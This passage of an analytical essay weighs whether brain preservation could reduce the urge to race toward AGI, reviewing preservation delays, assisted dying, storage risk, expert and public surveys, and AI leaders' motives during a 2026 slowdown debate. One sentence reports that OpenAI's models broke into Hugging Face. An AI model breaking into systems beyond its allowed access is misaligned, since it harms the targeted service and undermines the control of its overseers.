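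Many cases fall far short of this. Song writes that people often die alone late at night, or slip into a coma and accumulate brain damage for hours or weeks before legal death. Relatives forget to phone or don't want to, and sometimes days pass before anyone does. Volunteer teams turn up with flat batteries or faulty equipment.

An often-repeated figure for these delays has little evidence behind it. Harms writes that most cryonics clients wait over a day between legal death and cryopreservation, and puts "(90%)" after the claim. The percentage is Harms's confidence that the claim is true, not the share of clients who wait that long. Each such percentage in the essay links to a prediction market where readers can bet on the claim. Harms calls this claim "hard to check" on its market page, *Did most cryopreserved humans go 24 hours before cryopreservation?*, and cites no case records there.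 The market's estimate stood at 79%, based on very little betting.

The market also measures the delay until the body has vitrified at cryogenic temperatures. A team could cool a body at once, perfuse it within the hour, drive it across Europe to a storage site and still take more than a day. So even if Harms is right, we can't tell from the claim how long the typical brain stayed warm or went without fixative or antifreeze.

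A commenter on the market page summarised a case report from Tomorrow Bio that does give the stages:

| Time since the heart stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 15 minutes | Official declaration of death |
| 3.5 hours | Patient reaches the company's ambulance |
| 4.5 hours | Ambulance loses power |
| 6 hours | Power returns |
| 7 hours | Surgery and perfusion begin |
| 11 hours | Perfusion ends |

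The team then packed the patient in dry ice and drove from Germany to Switzerland. The commenter couldn't tell whether vitrification happened 15 hours or more than 25 hours after the heart stopped, so even this well-documented case might fall on either side of the market's cutoff.

Seven hours is 30 times the 14-minute limit that Nectome found in pigs. Cooling slows the damage, but probably not enough. By the rough rule that reaction rates halve with every 10 °C drop in temperature, seven hours at 7 °C would do about as much damage as 52 minutes at body temperature. This patient must have been much warmer than 7 °C for some of that time, since the team could do little before the declaration of death.

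Tomorrow Bio scanned the patient with CT at −80 °C and again at −196 °C. A CT scan can show which parts of a brain took up antifreeze and which probably froze. A well-preserved brain must have a good scan, but a good scan doesn't prove that the brain was well preserved, because CT can't show synapses.

Alcor tries to shorten the delay after death by sending a team to the bedside beforehand, a practice Mike Darwin introduced there in the 1980s. This depends on predicting when the patient will die. In 2006 a patient's heart stopped about twelve hours before a planned transfer, when only one team member was present, as Chapman, Cremeens and colleagues reported in *Alcor News* (2006).

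A trained team can also happen to be nearby. In April 2026 a vehicle struck Mike Perry, one of Alcor's best-known figures, when Alcor had brought more than 30 surgeons, nurses, paramedics and others to a training course. He died at a nearby hospital. *See the World's First Whole-Body ITS Live!* (Cryonics Society, 2026) describes how Alcor handled his case while one team was returning from another patient and a second was preparing to leave for a third. Few people who die in an accident will have a trained team so close. In Britain, by contrast, *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026) reports that about a dozen people practised preparing a body at a Sheffield hotel in 2026.

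### What case records say about quality

The few judgements about the tissue itself are mixed. The Cryonics Society reports that Fahy called one Alcor patient's brain "astonishingly well preserved"; the cryobiologist John Bischof pointed out that it was not alive. A single brain can show that good preservation is possible, but not how common it is. Hayworth said in 2015 that online case reports clearly showed that cryonics companies' actual results were often far worse than the laboratory tissue he had examined. Alcor's own Cryonics Magazine published an admission in 2024 that in some important ways preservations "have not gotten better in decades". Harms estimates only a 15% chance that the typical client's brain is adequately perfused in the regions that matter most.

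Sparks Brain Preservation is more hopeful about late cases. Its *Services* says that the procedure should ideally begin within minutes, but that the organisation's research suggests "potentially sufficient" preservation up to 24 to 48 hours after death, especially if the body stays cool. It adds that results vary between cases for unknown reasons and that nobody has properly established the time limit.

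Sparks and Nectome partly use different standards. Nectome requires that fluid can still reach the whole brain and that the wiring is traceable afterwards. Sparks accepts brains that no longer meet that standard. If the damage is severe, its technicians open the skull and put the brain straight into formaldehyde instead of pumping fixative through the blood vessels. Some structure may survive even then, as it did in the woman whose brain went into fixative after 20 hours. Each organisation has a commercial interest in its own standard, since Nectome sells planned procedures and Sparks takes people who have already died.

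Harms points out that no outside party has confirmed that Sparks perfuses brains consistently well. Its published images look good, but even a damaged brain can have patches that look good. Randomly sampling every patient's brain and having an outside laboratory read the images would do more to settle the value of c in practice than another excellent result in a healthy animal.

### Why the best case is a planned death

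A 14-minute limit leaves no time to fly a team across a country. In 2021, Song and two assistants took 22 minutes to preserve a pig, but by 2026 she usually needed about five to seven minutes. If the surgery takes seven minutes in a person, seven remain to confirm that the heart has stopped, declare death and move the body. Nectome therefore relies on assisted dying, with its team waiting next door.

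According to Harms, assisted dying is lawful in more than a dozen US jurisdictions, including Oregon, Washington, California, New York, Vermont and Washington, D.C., as well as in Canada, the Netherlands, Spain, Austria, Switzerland and much of Australia. Oregon, Vermont and Switzerland accept non-residents. Arizona and Michigan, where Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have their facilities, do not allow it.

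In Oregon the patient must find two doctors who agree that death is likely within six months. The patient must ask for the medication aloud, make a written request in front of witnesses, and ask aloud again at least 15 days after the first request and two days after the written one. People likely to die sooner can skip the waiting periods. The patient must take the medication without help. Someone travelling from another state needs to be well enough to spend several weeks there.

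These rules leave many deaths outside the window:

- Heart attacks, strokes and accidents can kill people with no warning, and a coroner may hold the body for an autopsy.
- People who die alone may lie undiscovered for hours or days.
- People with advanced dementia usually can't make a valid request. By then the disease has also destroyed much of what preservation is supposed to keep.
- Most of the world's people live where assisted dying is illegal, and many who live where it is legal would refuse it.

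Harms estimates that perhaps three-quarters of Americans could in theory qualify. About half of people who die on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, are already in hospice, which also requires a six-month prognosis. Harms assumes that others could see different doctors until one gave them that prognosis. The estimate is better read as an upper limit, because Harms sets aside cost and assumes that patients act early, while they can still travel and think clearly.

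A planned death doesn't guarantee a good preservation either. The drugs used in Oregon can take hours to kill, and a dying person's brain may be short of oxygen for much of that time. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy and did not die this way. Harms gives a 45% chance that full perfusion will be impossible in at least a quarter of real cases, and a 75% chance that Nectome will lose significant parts of many early clients' brains while it learns. Canada, Spain and the Netherlands let a doctor inject the drugs, which is quicker, but unlike Oregon they do not accept foreigners.

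Nectome had not yet used its new procedure on a person when Harms visited in March 2026. The staff were preparing to preserve someone's dog, their first commercial sale, and were in touch with one likely human client in poor health. In May, Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reported that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. The volunteers would have to donate their bodies and brains for research. Song had earlier perfused a human brain 90 minutes after an assisted death, but this was far outside the time window, so it did not test the plan.

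### Keeping people in storage

The first cryonics organisations lost almost everyone they preserved. They charged relatives for ongoing refrigeration, and families usually stopped paying after a year or two. The Cryonics Society of California, which kept bodies in a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, ran out of money, and its patients thawed. Bedford is the exception and is still in storage.

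Alcor and the other organisations that appeared in the 1970s learned from this and asked for the money in advance. They copied the way cemeteries fund the upkeep of graves. A member typically takes out life insurance that pays the organisation at death. Part of the money covers the procedure, and the organisation invests the rest and pays for storage from the returns. Alcor keeps these investments in separate Patient Care Trusts and intends to pay for storage from their income alone.

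*A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* puts the fund at about $17.3 million in 2022, or roughly $70,000 for each of 248 patients. If Alcor spent 2% of it a year, it would have about $1,400 per patient annually for rent, staff and liquid nitrogen. Whether that is enough depends on how many patients chose to store only their heads, since ten heads fit in the space of one body. *The Allocation of Long Term Care Costs at Alcor* (Merkle, 2012) discusses how to divide the costs fairly between head-only and whole-body patients.

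Advance payment doesn't remove every risk. Inflation has left some older contracts too small to cover their costs, and the Cryonics Institute relies on two full-time staff, donations and volunteers. When the storage company CryoSpan shut down in 2002, though, other cryonics organisations took in its patients.

Sparks lets people pay after the procedure unless they want liquid nitrogen storage, and keeps most brains in preservative fluid in a refrigerator. Nectome plans to transfer its clients to a separate non-profit, which did not exist in spring 2026. The non-profit's endowment would be about 100 times the yearly cost of storage, so it would need to spend only 1% a year.

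Alcor's steel tanks for conventional storage have no power supply, and someone tops up the liquid nitrogen once a week, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026). A power cut therefore does no immediate harm, but the tanks need a steady supply of nitrogen and someone to add it.

As a vitrified body cools from about −140 °C to −196 °C, its tissues shrink at different rates and can crack. The cracks may not destroy the information on either side, but they would make repair much harder. In August 2026 the Swiss site that Tomorrow Bio uses received the first human-sized tank designed to hold a body at about −140 °C. The company was still testing it in September. The tank should reduce cracking, but it is less reliable than older tanks because it depends on sensors and electronics and may need refilling more often.

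A small yearly chance of losing everyone in storage adds up over a long wait. If the chance of such a loss is p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rates in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any organisation.

| Yearly chance of failure | Still stored after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
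| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |

The track record is still too short to distinguish between these rows. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each operated for about 50 years without going bankrupt and letting their patients thaw. Even if the true risk of such a failure were 3% a year for each organisation, there would be about a 5% chance that both lasted 50 years. They are also the survivors, so their record makes the field look safer than it is. A risk of 0.5% or even 1% a year is tolerable for someone who expects AGI within 20 years, but someone who wants the world to wait a century needs storage far more dependable than anyone has yet had time to demonstrate.

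## Surveys of neuroscientists, physicians and the public

No case record shows whether a patient's memories are still in the brain, so any estimate of c has to rely on expert opinion. The 40% and 25% figures in Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay on AI risk come from two surveys he ran with Kendziorra of Tomorrow Biostasis and Andrew McKenzie of Oregon Brain Preservation.

### What neuroscientists expect a preserved brain to keep

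In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie emailed a survey to two groups of neuroscientists (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). One group had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other had presented work at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference, between 2022 and 2024. The researchers offered the engram group $75 and the conference group $20. They received replies from 33 of the engram researchers they reached (12.1%) and 279 of the conference group (7.3%). Of these 312 people, 230 finished the survey.

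The team described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation and told respondents to assume that the procedure had succeeded and the brain would stay preserved indefinitely. It then asked how likely the brain was to "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

That median is a poor guide to individual views, because the answers cluster around 10% and 75%. Respondents seem not to have known how divided their field was, since they tended to expect their colleagues to give figures similar to their own.

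"At least some" memories is also a low bar, so the team asked a harder question: whether a whole brain emulation would reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The hypothetical emulation would be built from a map of the preserved brain and recordings of brain activity from other animals of the same species. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal before its brain was preserved.

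Many of the doubters, then, seem to think that structure alone is not enough. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie reads the results the same way but thinks the doubters are wrong, because memories survive periods when the brain has no electrical activity. This is a good reason to think the structure holds the information, but a weaker reason to think anyone could interpret it without recordings of that brain's activity. A dying person could not easily supply those recordings, since the survey question assumed detailed measurements of individual brain cells.

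Respondents were similarly hesitant on other questions. While 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, only 45.6% agreed that someone could in principle read even one specific memory from a complete static map of a brain that included its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

The engram researchers gave a median estimate of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group. Only 25 engram researchers finished the survey, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and respondents' self-rated expertise in memory had almost no relation to their estimates. It would still be useful to know whether researchers who study memory traces are more doubtful.

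The median respondent gave even odds of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The team did not ask respondents to assume that AGI had already gone well, which is a condition of c. Someone who expects superintelligence within 20 years therefore has little reason to adopt the 2125 date.

### What doctors said

For the second survey, the team recruited 334 US doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online community for medical professionals. They used quotas to recruit 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists from fields such as neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. The results appear in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026).

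The doctors read about an elderly patient of sound mind who had asked for preservation, suffered a cardiac arrest and been successfully preserved within minutes. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses, with the key molecules still in place. The team asked how probable it was that the brain still held "a significant amount" of the information behind long-term memory and personality, such that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future. The median answer was 25.5%, and the medians by specialty ranged from about 20% to 30%.

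Among the doctors, 27.9% found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it somewhat or very implausible.

The scenario is optimistic, since Hayworth judged the wiring untraceable even in Song's best-preserved human brain. The question also combines whether the information is there with whether anyone could ever use it, so a doctor who thought the memories were intact but revival impossible might reasonably have answered zero. The gap between 25% and 40% doesn't show that doctors are more pessimistic than neuroscientists, because "a significant amount" is a higher bar than "at least some".

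Their answers on medical practice bear on how good real cases could become:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a dying patient a blood thinner to improve preservation | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| Starting after an assisted death | 68% | 11.4% |
| Starting once the patient is unconscious from the drugs but before the heart stops | 44.3% | 28.8% |

As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country permits preservation to start while the patient's blood is still circulating. If one did, Nectome's 14-minute limit would matter much less there. But these survey answers are opinions about what doctors and patients should be free to do. More doctors would allow the early start than find revival plausible, so some must be willing to permit a procedure they don't expect to work.

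### How far to trust the answers

More than 90% of the neuroscientists the team contacted did not reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so cryonics enthusiasts at least had no special reason to open it. The doctors' invitation revealed the subject in its title, which referred to "preservation procedures post declaration of death", and this could have attracted people with strong opinions on either side. The paper doesn't report how many doctors saw the invitation, so their response rate is unknown.

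Some of the doctors probably took the survey mainly for the $28 or $43 payment. The team discarded 41 responses that were completed in under three minutes, since the survey was meant to take about 15.

Neither neuroscientists nor physicians have much expertise in this exact question. A neuroscientist who knows a great deal about synapses may know nothing about fixatives, and medical training doesn't prepare anyone to forecast the distant future. Respondents who have just read a page of background and must pick a number between 0 and 100 may choose a middling one for lack of a better idea. One doctor said of consciousness that "It's very difficult to restore something we don't understand".

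Doctors who called themselves more familiar with preservation gave somewhat higher estimates, though the correlation was weak (0.26, where 1 would be perfect). In epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026), Zeleznikow-Johnston says that much of the hesitancy may come from unfamiliarity. The survey paper notes that the correlation could also arise because doctors who already like the idea of life extension are the ones who read up on preservation.

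All three researchers have a stake in the results. Kendziorra and McKenzie work for preservation providers, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of the practice. CryoDAO, an association that funds cryonics research and has Kendziorra on its board, paid for the survey of neuroscientists. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston admits that the doctors' answers "were the kind of results I was hoping for". He has published the questions and raw data, and asks sceptics to repeat the survey.

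The surveys are decent evidence that many neuroscientists and doctors don't consider preservation absurd, but they are too weak to establish that the true figure is 25% or 40% rather than, say, 10% or 60%.

### From retained information to restoration

Both medians concern whether information would be kept under ideal conditions, but people tend to read them as the odds of revival. In his essay on the doctors, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that the typical American doctor gives preservation a 25% probability of eventually enabling revival under ideal conditions. He compares this with CPR for people whose hearts stop outside hospital, about 22% of whom survive long enough to be admitted. He concedes that the comparison is "a bit apples-to-oranges", but it is weaker than that suggests, because the CPR figure is based on a count of actual survivors, while the 25% is an opinion about whether one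 condition for revival would hold in a hypothetical patient.

The published paper makes the same mistake once, when it describes the chance that revival is possible as a "25.5% revival success", as if it were the chance that revival happens. The question's wording is partly responsible, since it mentioned revival.

Other coverage misreported the probability as a share of doctors. According to the epocrates headline, one in four doctors say preservation could work, and according to The Medical Republic's *Groovy baby*, one in four think "we could bring people back to life". Both figures happen to be close to the 27.9% of doctors who actually found some form of revival plausible. The title of a forum post, *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, similarly simplifies the neuroscientists' figure, although the post itself mentions other uncertainties.

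McKenzie lists what else has to go right. Preservation in the actual case must be close enough to the ideal that the information survives. The brain must stay preserved, and civilisation must last. Somebody must then develop revival technology and use it on this particular person. Because c is conditional on AGI having gone well, it already covers much of the concern about civilisation and technology, but the rest of the concerns remain.

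The example below uses illustrative percentages to show how quickly the figure falls for someone who has signed up. The 15% is Harms's estimate for adequate perfusion in a typical cryonics case, and the 90% assumes 20 years of storage with a 0.5% yearly risk of failure.

| Step | Planned death | Unplanned death |
|---|---|---|
| The case is close enough to ideal | 60% | 15% |
| Storage lasts until revival | 90% | 90% |
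| Someone can and does revive this person | 80% | 80% |
| c, starting from the neuroscientists' 40% | 17% | 4% |
| c, starting from the doctors' 25% | 11% | 3% |

In the timing model's 20% case, a c of 17% for everyone would lengthen the best delay from 0.7 years to about 2.3 years, while a c of 3% would lengthen it to only 0.9 years. The quality of the preservation case matters more here than which of the two surveys is used. McKenzie agrees that case quality is the field's biggest problem, ahead of the quality of the best preservations and the safety of storage.

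He warns against estimating the steps separately and multiplying the results, because the steps are connected. If today's best procedures do keep the information, evidence for that should build up. The field would then grow, its organisations would become more competent, and more money would go into revival. Each percentage should therefore be the chance of that step *given* that the earlier ones have succeeded, which will usually be higher than a guess made in isolation. This correction is fair, but the growth he describes would take years and can't improve the preservation of someone who dies before then.

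The split among neuroscientists also leads to very different values of c. With the same assumptions about a planned death, a respondent who gave 75% would arrive at a c of 32%, and one who gave 10% would arrive at 4%. Doubt that an emulation would be the same person would lower c further. Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that the team did not ask the neuroscientists whether an emulation would be the same person or whether it would be conscious.

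### How many people say they would do it

Uptake depends first on how many people want to be preserved, and researchers have surveyed the public about this for over a decade. An early example is *Attitudes and Acceptance Toward the Technology of Cryonics in Germany* (Kaiser, Gross and colleagues, 2014), and the polling company YouGov asked Britons in 2018. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) recruited people through the classified advertising site Craigslist. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) has the largest sample, from a YouGov poll commissioned for the religious think tank Theos. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent answers, from spring 2025.

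| Survey | People asked | Had heard of it | Open to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | 1,000 Germans | 47% | 22% |
| YouGov | British adults | – | 13% |
| Gillett and colleagues | 1,478 US internet users | 75% | 20% |
| Waite and Spencer | 5,153 UK adults | – | 13% |
| Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues | 249 Swiss adults | 53% | 20% |

These figures show no sign of a rise over time, though differences in wording make them hard to compare. The German respondents said only that they could imagine it. YouGov told people to ignore the cost. Waite and Spencer asked about being revived "centuries later", a much longer wait than the hedge argument requires.

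The American and Swiss respondents first read about a case in which a team begins work the moment the heart stops, and were told that a well-preserved brain might hold enough information to restore consciousness. Kendziorra is an author of both papers, and the American advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so the 20% figures may be a little high.

Saying yes to a survey also requires no commitment. In the American sample, 6% said they intended to be cryopreserved, but 81% of those had done nothing about it. Gillett and colleagues calculated that if 6% of all Americans intended to do it, that would be about 21 million people, compared with some 3,100 who had made arrangements.

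The people most open to preservation are the least likely to need it soon. In YouGov's 2018 poll, 25% of Britons aged 18 to 24 said they would accept it, compared with only 4% of those aged 65 or over, who account for most deaths. If 4% of dying people used preservation and it worked half the time, c for the population would be 2%. In the timing model, that would justify only about two extra months of delay. Waite and Spencer suspect that today's young people could well lose their enthusiasm as they age, but only surveys that follow the same people for decades could show whether they do.

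### Why people refuse

Disbelief is the most obvious reason. In the 2018 poll, 70% of Britons thought that nobody frozen so far would ever be revived, and only 6% of them would accept preservation for themselves. Among the 14% who thought that some of the frozen would be revived, 48% would accept it. Better evidence might therefore raise demand substantially. But about half of those who expected some revivals didn't say yes even with cost set aside, so a successful experiment would not persuade everyone.

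Many people don't want a much longer life. In the poll for Theos, 60% said they would not want to live forever even if scientists could engineer it, and 19% said they would. In a 2013 Pew survey, 56% of American adults said they would not want to live to 120 (Pew Research Center, 2016). Some of this resistance may be to a long old age, since 44% of Gillett's respondents would take another 100 *youthful* years.

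People who refuse preservation because it costs too much, or because they think it's nonsense, may still want AGI quickly. Those who refuse because they don't want to live much past 90 have far less to gain from the centuries of life that make haste look worthwhile in Bostrom's model, though they may still want a cure if they have cancer.

The most common worry in the American survey was waking up without loved ones (45%), and 29% worried that they wouldn't understand the society they woke up in. In *Interest in biostasis*, a 2021 survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, about half were concerned about being revived in a bad condition. They were more likely than other respondents to say they would be more interested if their closest friends and family signed up.

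Relatives can also be an obstacle. A quarter of the Swiss respondents would not support a family member's decision to be cryopreserved, and 45% named family wishes as a factor in choosing arrangements after death.

Religion matters less than one might expect. In the poll for Theos, 9% of people who prayed at least weekly would want to be frozen, compared with 14% of those who never prayed. Among people who definitely believed in life after death, 81% rejected the idea, as did 80% of those who definitely didn't. The least interested blog readers were those whose main objection was religious or was that preservation is selfish, but this result reflects a committed minority more than believers in general.

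The most common reason the Americans gave for not signing up was that they had never thought about it until then (49%). Others found it too complicated or didn't know how to sign up (23%), or thought they could do it later (18%). Only 7% cited distrust of the providers, and 5% cited social stigma.

Cost came second, at 39%. It may be the easiest objection to address, because the blog readers who worried most about cost were among the most interested in preservation. In the American survey, 37% said they would be significantly more likely to sign up if preservation cost the same as cremation. But respondents had little idea of the real price, which Gillett and colleagues put at between $25,000 and $300,000. Two in five guessed less than $25,000, so some who called preservation too expensive may have been objecting to a price below the actual range.

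## Evidence on whether fear of death drives AI development

Even if preservation were cheap and most people used it, it would slow AI only if concern about death is part of why developers are hurrying. Some developers might want AI to arrive in time to save their own lives, while others might want it to save the public from disease. A preservation contract could be enough for developers worried about their own deaths, but those worried about the public would need preservation for millions of people.

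### What developers say about disease and death

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started out as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would be the most effective way to speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written two months before Part 2, Amodei (2026) says he feels "the urgency personally". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

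So mortality helped bring the future head of a leading AI company into the field. But he presents these experiences as reasons to want cures for everyone, and doesn't say he needs AI soon to stay alive himself. Hassabis's hope of curing all disease within a decade or so is also about public benefit.

Similarly, even an excellent preservation procedure would address only part of Andreessen's complaint that slowing AI amounts to murder. His examples of deaths that AI could prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Preservation would rescue few people killed in crashes or by friendly fire.

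People who openly want AI for their own survival mostly don't run AI companies. One such person wrote *Saying the quiet part out loud*. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a LessWrong discussion from February 2025, quotes another, who had replied to Yudkowsky on X. This person really wanted to live forever and thought there was only a small chance that AGI would spare humanity and cure ageing, but an even smaller chance of a cure in their lifetime without AGI. The hedge argument is meant for people in this position, since preservation would give them a third option.

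Ray Kurzweil, the futurist and Google researcher, comes closest to an exception. He is in his late seventies and has written for decades about living long enough to benefit from technologies he expects to end ageing.

### Motives that preservation would leave in place

Even Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death mainly drives AI companies. He points out that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk are all middle-aged and have no urgent personal reason to bring AI forward by a year.

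Rough arithmetic supports him. A healthy man in his early forties has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next two years. A two-year delay that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9% would therefore improve his chance of surviving, even without preservation. Fear of dying before AGI gives a selfish developer of that age very little reason to race, so a hedge would remove little of his motive.

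His parents have more to lose from the delay. If his mother has a 10% chance of dying during the same two years, the delay would have to remove the entire 10% risk from AI just to leave her no worse off. If fear of death does make developers hurry, they may fear for their parents more than for themselves, and in that case preserving the developers would not help much.

Money is the most obvious rival explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei partly agrees, warning that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

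Ambition may also drive AI development. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than strictly commercial incentives do. He cites the heroic tone of an earlier essay by Amodei, which ended "We have no time to lose." This is weak evidence of motive, and a few months later Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. Still, someone who wants to be remembered for building AGI would lose that chance by waiting, whether or not they could be preserved.

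Governments and companies also fear losing to rivals. In November 2026, Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Preservation is relevant to only some of the benefits, and not to the other two reasons.

Many people who favour faster AI development also think the danger is small. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, but admitted that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, no delay is worthwhile unless c is above about 75%. So someone who thinks the risk is that low can care deeply about the dying, believe that preservation has a fair chance of working,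 and still want AGI at once.

The death toll could still be a *justification*, which is the role Zeleznikow-Johnston gives it. Tristan Harris, who lost his mother to cancer in 2018, explains its appeal in the Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*. If AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down seems to be letting people die, however serious the risks. He says accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress might have saved.

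### The slowdown debate of September 2026

This justification matters only if it affects what people decide, and it could have done so in the September debate. Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

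Amodei opened the essay with the cures he expects within five to ten years. If the slowdown postponed them by one or two years, 60 to 120 million people might die too soon to use them, on the most generous assumptions about what AI could cure. He was therefore willing to accept a delay that, by his own forecast, could lead to many deaths.

He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Both developments concern the danger of going fast. Waiting had not become any less deadly for the sick, and no new form of preservation had reassured him.

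*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply to Amodei's call to slow down. Altman agreed, said that OpenAI had been discussing a slowdown for weeks, and promised to let in evaluators too. His reply did not mention disease or death. Musk also backed the call (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), and so did Hassabis.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed slowing down and advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it has a commercial interest in speed. Karpf liked the idea of slowing down but objected to letting the industry police itself.

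The deaths caused by delay were background to these exchanges, not the point in dispute. They might matter more in a debate about a longer delay. Amodei was asking for slower progress, which he said would "still seem fast", so nobody had to defend keeping cures from dying people for ten or twenty years. In November, he again cited the benefits of AI among his reasons for opposing a pause.

### AI figures who have arranged to be preserved

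Altman is the best-known example. *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018) reports that in March 2018, when he was 32 and ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he was one of 25 people who had paid $10,000 to join Nectome's waiting list. He told MIT Technology Review, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

Altman seems to sincerely believe in emulation, but his deposit is weak evidence about why he develops AI. Y Combinator was backing Nectome at the time, so he may partly have wanted to support one of its companies. Nectome was also not yet selling the service (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*), so he had bought a place in a queue rather than a working hedge. He later led OpenAI through years of rapid development, then supported a slowdown in 2026. If he kept his place in the queue throughout, it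 can't explain why he changed course.

The same problem arises with Yudkowsky. In his 2008 post *You Only Live Twice*, he urged readers to sign up for cryonics immediately and said he had done so himself, paying for it with life insurance. His estimate of the danger from AI rose much later, and he now wants the world to stop building superintelligence. His cryonics arrangement is compatible with this view but evidently didn't cause it.

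Harms, another supporter of the hedge who has signed up for cryonics, has worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, and both belong to a community where cryonics and worry about AI are unusually common. In an early survey of LessWrong readers, 13% of experienced members had signed up, compared with none of the newcomers, even though the experienced members gave cryonics a lower chance of working (15% against 21%). Belonging to the community seems to lead people to sign up for reasons other than greater confidence in the procedure, and it could also lead them to worry about AI.

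Others who have signed up for cryonics favour rapid AI development. Kurzweil has arranged for Alcor to preserve him if he dies before ageing is cured. He declined to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and gave AI's benefits for medicine as one of his reasons. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, has also signed up for cryonics, though he has described doing so as more of an ideological statement than something he expects to work. He has argued that the alternative to continuing to develop AI is stagnation.

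A few cases like these can't establish an effect in either direction. We know only about people who chose to discuss their arrangements, and nobody knows what they would think about AI if they hadn't signed up. The cases do refute the strongest version of the hedge argument, that anyone with a preservation arrangement stops wanting to rush AI. Thiel's example also shows why counting contracts isn't enough, since a contract can't make people more patient if they don't expect to be revived.

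### Does cryonics encourage caution or haste?

LessWrong users have argued about this for years. In an early discussion, one commenter wrote that cryonics forces people to care about the future, which gives them a selfish reason to support work to prevent extinction. Another replied that people who had signed up would instead want to speed up superintelligence so that it arrived before they died.

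Several people pointed out that this was backwards. One wrote that cryonics "reduces the pain of delay", which summarizes the hedge argument. The critic conceded and tried to withdraw the comment.

The critic's better objection was about recruitment. To persuade people to sign up, advocates have to explain why a future civilisation might be able to revive them, which means telling them about superintelligence. This message would most attract people who most want to live forever, and some of them might go to work on AI. The critic thought that people concerned mainly with their own survival make poor guardians of a dangerous technology, partly because governments and rich businesses can easily frighten them. Another user expected that signing up would make people more hopeful about life after superintelligence, and so more supportive of research towards it.

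The dispute came up again in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, where one participant suggested that if society were more committed to life, some of the conditions that lead researchers to race might disappear. Another replied that cryonics can also stand for "I really want to live forever" or "every death is blood on our hands", and that both ideas are "very compatible with racing to AGI". The first participant agreed this was a good point but still suspected that, on balance, cryonics would make people take the danger from AI more seriously.

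Both sides could be right, because they describe different effects. Preservation could make existing developers more patient, while a campaign for it could bring in new developers who are less patient than average. The first effect follows fairly directly from the hedge, since a developer who might be revived later has less reason to rush. The second is more speculative, and it is probably small now because only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up for preservation. It could grow if advocates promoted preservation mainly by telling people that death is an emergency.

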